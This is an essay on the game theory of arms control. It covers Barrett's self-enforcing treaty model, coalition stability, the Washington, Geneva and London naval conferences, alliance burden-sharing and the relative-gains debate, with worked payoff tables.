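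A vote settles the outcome only if it binds the losers. In *How Democracy Resolves Conflict in Difficult Games*, Brams and Kilgour let the players of a prisoner's dilemma vote between the cooperative outcome and one that is worse for everybody, so voting for cooperation can never hurt a player. This works with two players or ten, but it changes the game, because nobody can arm after losing the vote. Zagare reads Hardin's result as an argument for a strong international organisation, and thinks it shows what the League of Nations and the United Nations lacked.

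### Treaties that enforce themselves

Economic research on environmental treaties offers a less optimistic view than Schofield's. No court can force a country to join such a treaty or stay in it, so the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties can survive without that enforcement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two different models and concluded that such treaties can do little. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asked the same question about a many-player prisoner's dilemma that includes Zagare's payoffs as a special case.

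In the 1998 model, each country first decides whether to sign. The signers then choose together to refrain or arm, whichever gives them the higher joint payoff. Finally, the outsiders choose separately, and they all arm. Barrett assumes that every signer keeps its word, so the only problem is getting countries to sign.

With ten states and r = 2, the payoffs are:

| Signers | Payoff to each signer | Payoff to each outsider | What a signer would get by leaving |
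|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | – | 1.8 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

A treaty among all ten states loses members. If one leaves, the other nine still do better by refraining than by arming, so they keep refraining and the leaver's payoff rises from 1 to 1.8. A member also gains by leaving a treaty of nine, eight or seven, but not one of six. If one of the six left, the other five would only break even by refraining, and in Barrett's model they would then arm. The leaver would get 0 instead of 0.2, so it stays. (The five break even only because of the numbers used here. If r were 1.9, they would lose by refraining.) No outsider wants to join the six either, because a seventh signer would get 0.4 instead of 1.2.

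The stable treaty is therefore the smallest cooperative coalition, which was only the starting point for Schofield. Barrett notes that deciding whether to sign is a game of chicken, in which each state would prefer to stay out but would sign if too few others did.

A clause requiring all ten signatures would not solve the problem if the states could renegotiate it. If one state refused to sign, the other nine would get 0.8 each if they dropped the clause and 0 if they gave up on the agreement, so the holdout could expect them to drop it.

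Barrett's most discouraging result concerns the size of the benefit. The table shows what happens among ten states as r rises.

| r | Signers in the stable treaty | Payoff to each state if all ten refrained | Total payoff lost because some states stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 21 |

When restraint is worth more, fewer states need to take part to make it worthwhile, so more can stay out without the agreement collapsing. All states therefore sign only when they have little to gain from restraint.

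Patience doesn't help much either. In Barrett's repeated version, a state that has armed must make amends by refraining for a round while all the others arm. Each of the others gets r/n in that round, but would get r − 1 if they all forgave the breach and refrained again. With ten states and r = 2, that is 0.2 against 1, so they would rather forgive, and a state that foresees this has no reason to fear punishment for arming. Ten states would carry out the punishment only if r were about 1.11 or less. For two states the limit is 2, which covers every prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. Two patient states can therefore always sustain a treaty, so an analyst who has studied only pairs would not suspect that three may be unable to.

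These results come from linear payoffs, but they hold more widely. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, reports that for a large set of payoff functions the stable group is small and improves only marginally on having no treaty.

### Why the two theories disagree

Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, calls the two positions the "small stable coalitions" thesis and the "grand stable coalition" thesis. They differ on what happens when a member leaves the coalition.

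Schofield's condition measures what a group can secure if everyone outside it arms. A state that leaves a treaty of ten can then count on only 0, so it should prefer to stay and get 1. Barrett assumes that the other nine do whatever is best for them after the departure. They keep refraining from arming, and the leaver gets 1.8. The two therefore differ on whether nine states would abandon a treaty that still benefits them in order to punish the tenth. Barrett's answer seems more realistic for governments that can meet and renegotiate at any time. For an all-or-nothing ban the two answers are the same, because the ban no longer benefits the other nine once one state leaves.

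Side payments alone cannot keep all ten states in the coalition. Each could get 1.8 units by leaving, so keeping them all would take 18, but universal restraint produces only 10. Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, also find that only a small number of countries would cooperate. The journal version, *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993), adds that payments can enlarge the group, possibly to include every country, but only with some form of commitment.

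In the ten-state example, six signers could persuade a seventh to join by paying it the 0.8 it would lose, and each of the six would still have about 0.27 instead of 0.2. But once there are seven, any of the original six could leave and get 1.2, since the others would carry on without it. Paying for a seventh member therefore gives each of the six a reason to leave, unless they have committed to stay.

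Foresight might help hold a coalition together, because a state thinking of leaving would have to consider who might follow it. *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) argues that the efficient arrangement is stable if coalitions can freely merge or break apart and care only about where they finally end up. In the example with ten states, however, foresight is not enough if the departures stop at six, because the first state to leave would end up with 1.2, more than the 1 it gave up.

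States could also form more than one treaty. If ten states have an r of 3, the smallest cooperative coalition has four members, and a single treaty would keep only four. But two separate treaties of four would both be stable, because either would collapse if a member left, and eight states would refrain instead of four. With a hundred states and r = 30, two treaties of four would still cover only eight. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* likewise reports that with many players, Barrett's result stands even if there are two agreements. A handful of great powers might benefit more from separate treaties than a hundred countries would.

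### Washington, Geneva and London

Zagare sees Schofield's process in the naval conferences of the 1920s and 1930s. In his account, the United States and Britain quickly formed a coalition at Washington in 1921 around a proposal by Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, to stop battleship building for ten years and fix the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan wanted 10:10:7 but accepted the lower ratio after the other two let it keep a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific.

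This does look like a side payment to bring in a third state. Limits on fortifications were worth a great deal to Japan, because an American fleet without forward bases would arrive weakened. The United States gave up little by accepting them. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes believed that Congress would never pay for those bases in peacetime anyway. Such a concession is better than a payment in money, since the recipient gains more than the giver loses. American code-breakers were also reading Japanese cables, which helped the Americans judge what to offer by confirming what Japan would need to accept the ratio, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the conferences.

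But the case for a cooperative coalition requires more than an early agreement between two of the three. It also requires that the United States and Britain expected to gain from restraint even if Japan kept building, and there is little sign of that in 1921. President Harding told Hughes that if the others would not agree, the United States would race them. Japan was not the only one bargaining, since Britain also insisted on keeping a ship, the *Hood*. The Washington treaty may have been a single bargain among all three navies that happened to succeed.

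The 1927 Geneva conference tried to extend the limits to cruisers and other smaller ships. The United States and Britain agreed that their fleets should be equal but disagreed about what equality meant. Britain wanted about seventy cruisers, mostly light ones to guard its trade routes, while the American navy wanted heavy ships with eight-inch guns that could cross the Pacific. Zagare concludes that no cooperative coalition ever formed, so nobody could make Japan an offer.

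Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1995) complicates this account because a different pair, Britain and Japan, came close to an agreement. Japanese delegates gave way on light cruisers, hoping Britain would support a better ratio for Japan, but the resulting proposal had little support in London or Tokyo and none in Washington. In Zagare's race, any two states can form a coalition because all three are alike, but the three powers in 1927 were not. One American admiral threatened Japan with a race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth", and a treaty that left out the best-funded navy would probably have been worth little to the other two. The American secretary of state also complained that he had nothing to offer at Geneva, whereas at the earlier Washington conference the United States could give up battleships it was already building.

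Britain then tried a naval compromise with France, which failed. Hall (1982) describes it as part of the low point in Anglo-American relations that followed Geneva.

The 1930 London naval conference best fits Schofield's theory, in which the last to join a coalition gets the best terms. The United States and Britain settled their cruiser dispute beforehand, then dealt with Japan. The compromise gave Japan nearly 70% of American strength in smaller ships overall. For heavy cruisers the figure was only about 60%, but the United States agreed to build its own so slowly that Japan would still have 72% in 1935. Fanning judges that Japan gained the most relative to what each country had wanted.

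There was a threat as well as a payment. While Tokyo argued over the compromise, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, hinted that the United States and Britain would sign a treaty without Japan. This suggests that the two countries expected to gain from a treaty between themselves. In Zagare's race, such a treaty would have helped Japan, which would have received a payoff of 4/3 as the only state free to build. But the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, warned that failure would start a race Japan could not win. A treaty between the other two would have ended their rivalry and left them free to outbuild Japan. The benefits of naval restraint did not automatically go to everybody, unlike in Schofield's and Barrett's theories.

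The coalition could not win over every naval power. France would not sign the cruiser limits without a security guarantee, and President Hoover refused even to promise to consult. A security guarantee is hard to offer in part, and the United States was unwilling to offer a full one. Three of the five naval powers went ahead with the limits, the kind of partial treaty Barrett would expect.

Japan's departure from the naval treaties tests the other half of the theories. Japan demanded a fleet as large as the American or British one, and in 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving. The United States and Britain still refused the demand at the second London conference, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The talks continued without them until 26 March, according to the Office of the Historian's *London Naval Conference, 1935*, and produced the treaty whose limits its members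 soon had to raise.

Barrett's theory can explain why a state would leave a treaty that the others would keep without it. But Japan's departure was not the usual kind of free riding, because its navy knew that it was inviting a race. The payoffs had also changed. In the 1920s, governments saw warships as a waste of money that held back prosperity. By the mid-1930s, according to the Naval Institute's history, spending on warships seemed to revive the economy, so restraint cost more. In Zagare's race, if the cost of restraint rises from 1 to 1.5, r falls from 2 to 1.33, and two states no longer gain by refraining while the third arms.

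Three conferences among the same navies are a weak test. They support Schofield's point that agreement between the strongest rivals can open the way for a deal with the next, but they give no reason to think that a coalition that has grown to include everyone will last.

### Coalitions that arm

States can also combine to fight, and fear of this can wreck a treaty. If three states have equal forces, each may still be unable to defend itself against the other two combined, even if equal forces would make two rivals secure. A treaty among three states therefore also needs some assurance about who will side with whom.

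The Washington negotiators faced this problem. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and under the 5:5:3 ratio their combined fleets would have outnumbered the American fleet by 8 to 5. Britain and Japan gave up the alliance in return for a pact in which the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to consult each other. That eased the American fear, but it left Japan facing two navies with a combined strength of 10 to its 3. According to Fanning, the British ambassador in Tokyo reported that the Japanese seemed to see the conference as "a secret coalition between Great Britain and the United States". A state invited to join an arms agreement may see it as an alliance between the leading members, even when those members see it as mutual restraint.

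However, treating an alliance as one player can overstate how much it will arm. Olson and Zeckhauser's argument about NATO implies that allies arm less than a single country with the same resources would. Suppose that a large ally and a small one can each buy one unit of arms for 1, and that each unit, whoever buys it, is worth 1.5 to the large ally and 0.5 to the small one. Each unit is worth 2 to the alliance, so a single decision-maker would buy both. If the allies decide separately, only the large one buys a unit. The one-player model therefore predicts twice as many arms as the alliance buys.

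When allies spend less than their share on arms, they fail to cooperate with each other, but for their rival the effect is like an unnegotiated partial arms limit. A successful campaign to make allies pay their share could therefore look to the rival like a build-up. Zagare suggests that American pressure on European allies to spend more may fail in the end even if it works for a while, since the United States would go on providing most of the benefit.

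### When states care who gains more

So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. *Realists*, who hold that states compete above all for power, object that a government will turn down a good deal if its rival gains more from it. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepts that this concern for *relative gains* is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states, and even a good reason to describe their relations as a prisoner's dilemma. But he argues that it matters much less when there are more than two states. If so, a two-player model could be too pessimistic about cooperation.

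The following example, which is not Snidal's, shows how this can happen. Suppose a state values an outcome at its own payoff minus w times the average payoff of its rivals, so that it cares only about its own payoff when w is 0 and only about its lead when w is 1. Take the stag hunt with payoffs R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. With two states, each values mutual restraint at 4 − 4w. A state that arms alone gets 3 while its rival gets 0, so it values that outcome at 3. Arming alone is therefore better than mutual restraint whenever w is above 0.25, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

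When every pair in a larger group of n states plays this stag hunt, arming against one rival still lowers A's payoff by 1 and that rival's by 4. But the average payoff of A's rivals now falls by only 4/(n − 1), so A has to care more about its lead before arming is worthwhile. Under an all-or-nothing ban, however, one armed state takes 4 from every rival at once, so their average falls by the full 4.

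| States | Lowest w at which arming pays, sum of pairs | Lowest w at which arming pays, all-or-nothing ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Arming never pays | 0.25 |

If w is 0.4, a two-state model predicts that both states will arm, but three or more states could all refrain as long as the race is a sum of pairwise contests. Adding states does not have this effect if the weapon is so powerful that a single owner would dominate everyone else.

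Concern for relative gains can even make a coalition harder to form. In Zagare's race, two states that refrain while the third arms gain 1/3 each, but each one's two rivals gain 5/6 on average, because the outsider gains 4/3. If w is above 0.4, the two states prefer an all-out race to a treaty that benefits the outsider most. Snidal's argument works best for deals that benefit only the states that make them.

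Grieco, Powell and Snidal continue the dispute in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Joseph Grieco, a realist, argues that the assumptions in Snidal's model let him avoid the realists' case. Snidal replies with another proof that the effect weakens as states are added, and says this one does not need those assumptions.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, questions two other assumptions. States may compare percentage gains instead of absolute ones, and new states usually appear because an old one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. A gain of 5 adds 5% to a state with a strength of 100, but 10% to a successor state with half that strength. Mosher finds that under these assumptions, concern for relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises.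 Snidal allows that such concern may still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate, as is usual in a nuclear or naval race.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) raises a more radical objection from bargaining theory. It argues that anything important enough for states to fight over is divisible, and whatever one side gets the other loses, so all gains are relative. This is true of the ratio between fleets, since at Washington Japan could move from 60% to 70% of American strength only by reducing the American lead. But the gains from cutting the total were not all relative, because all three countries saved money by scrapping battleships, whatever ratio they chose.
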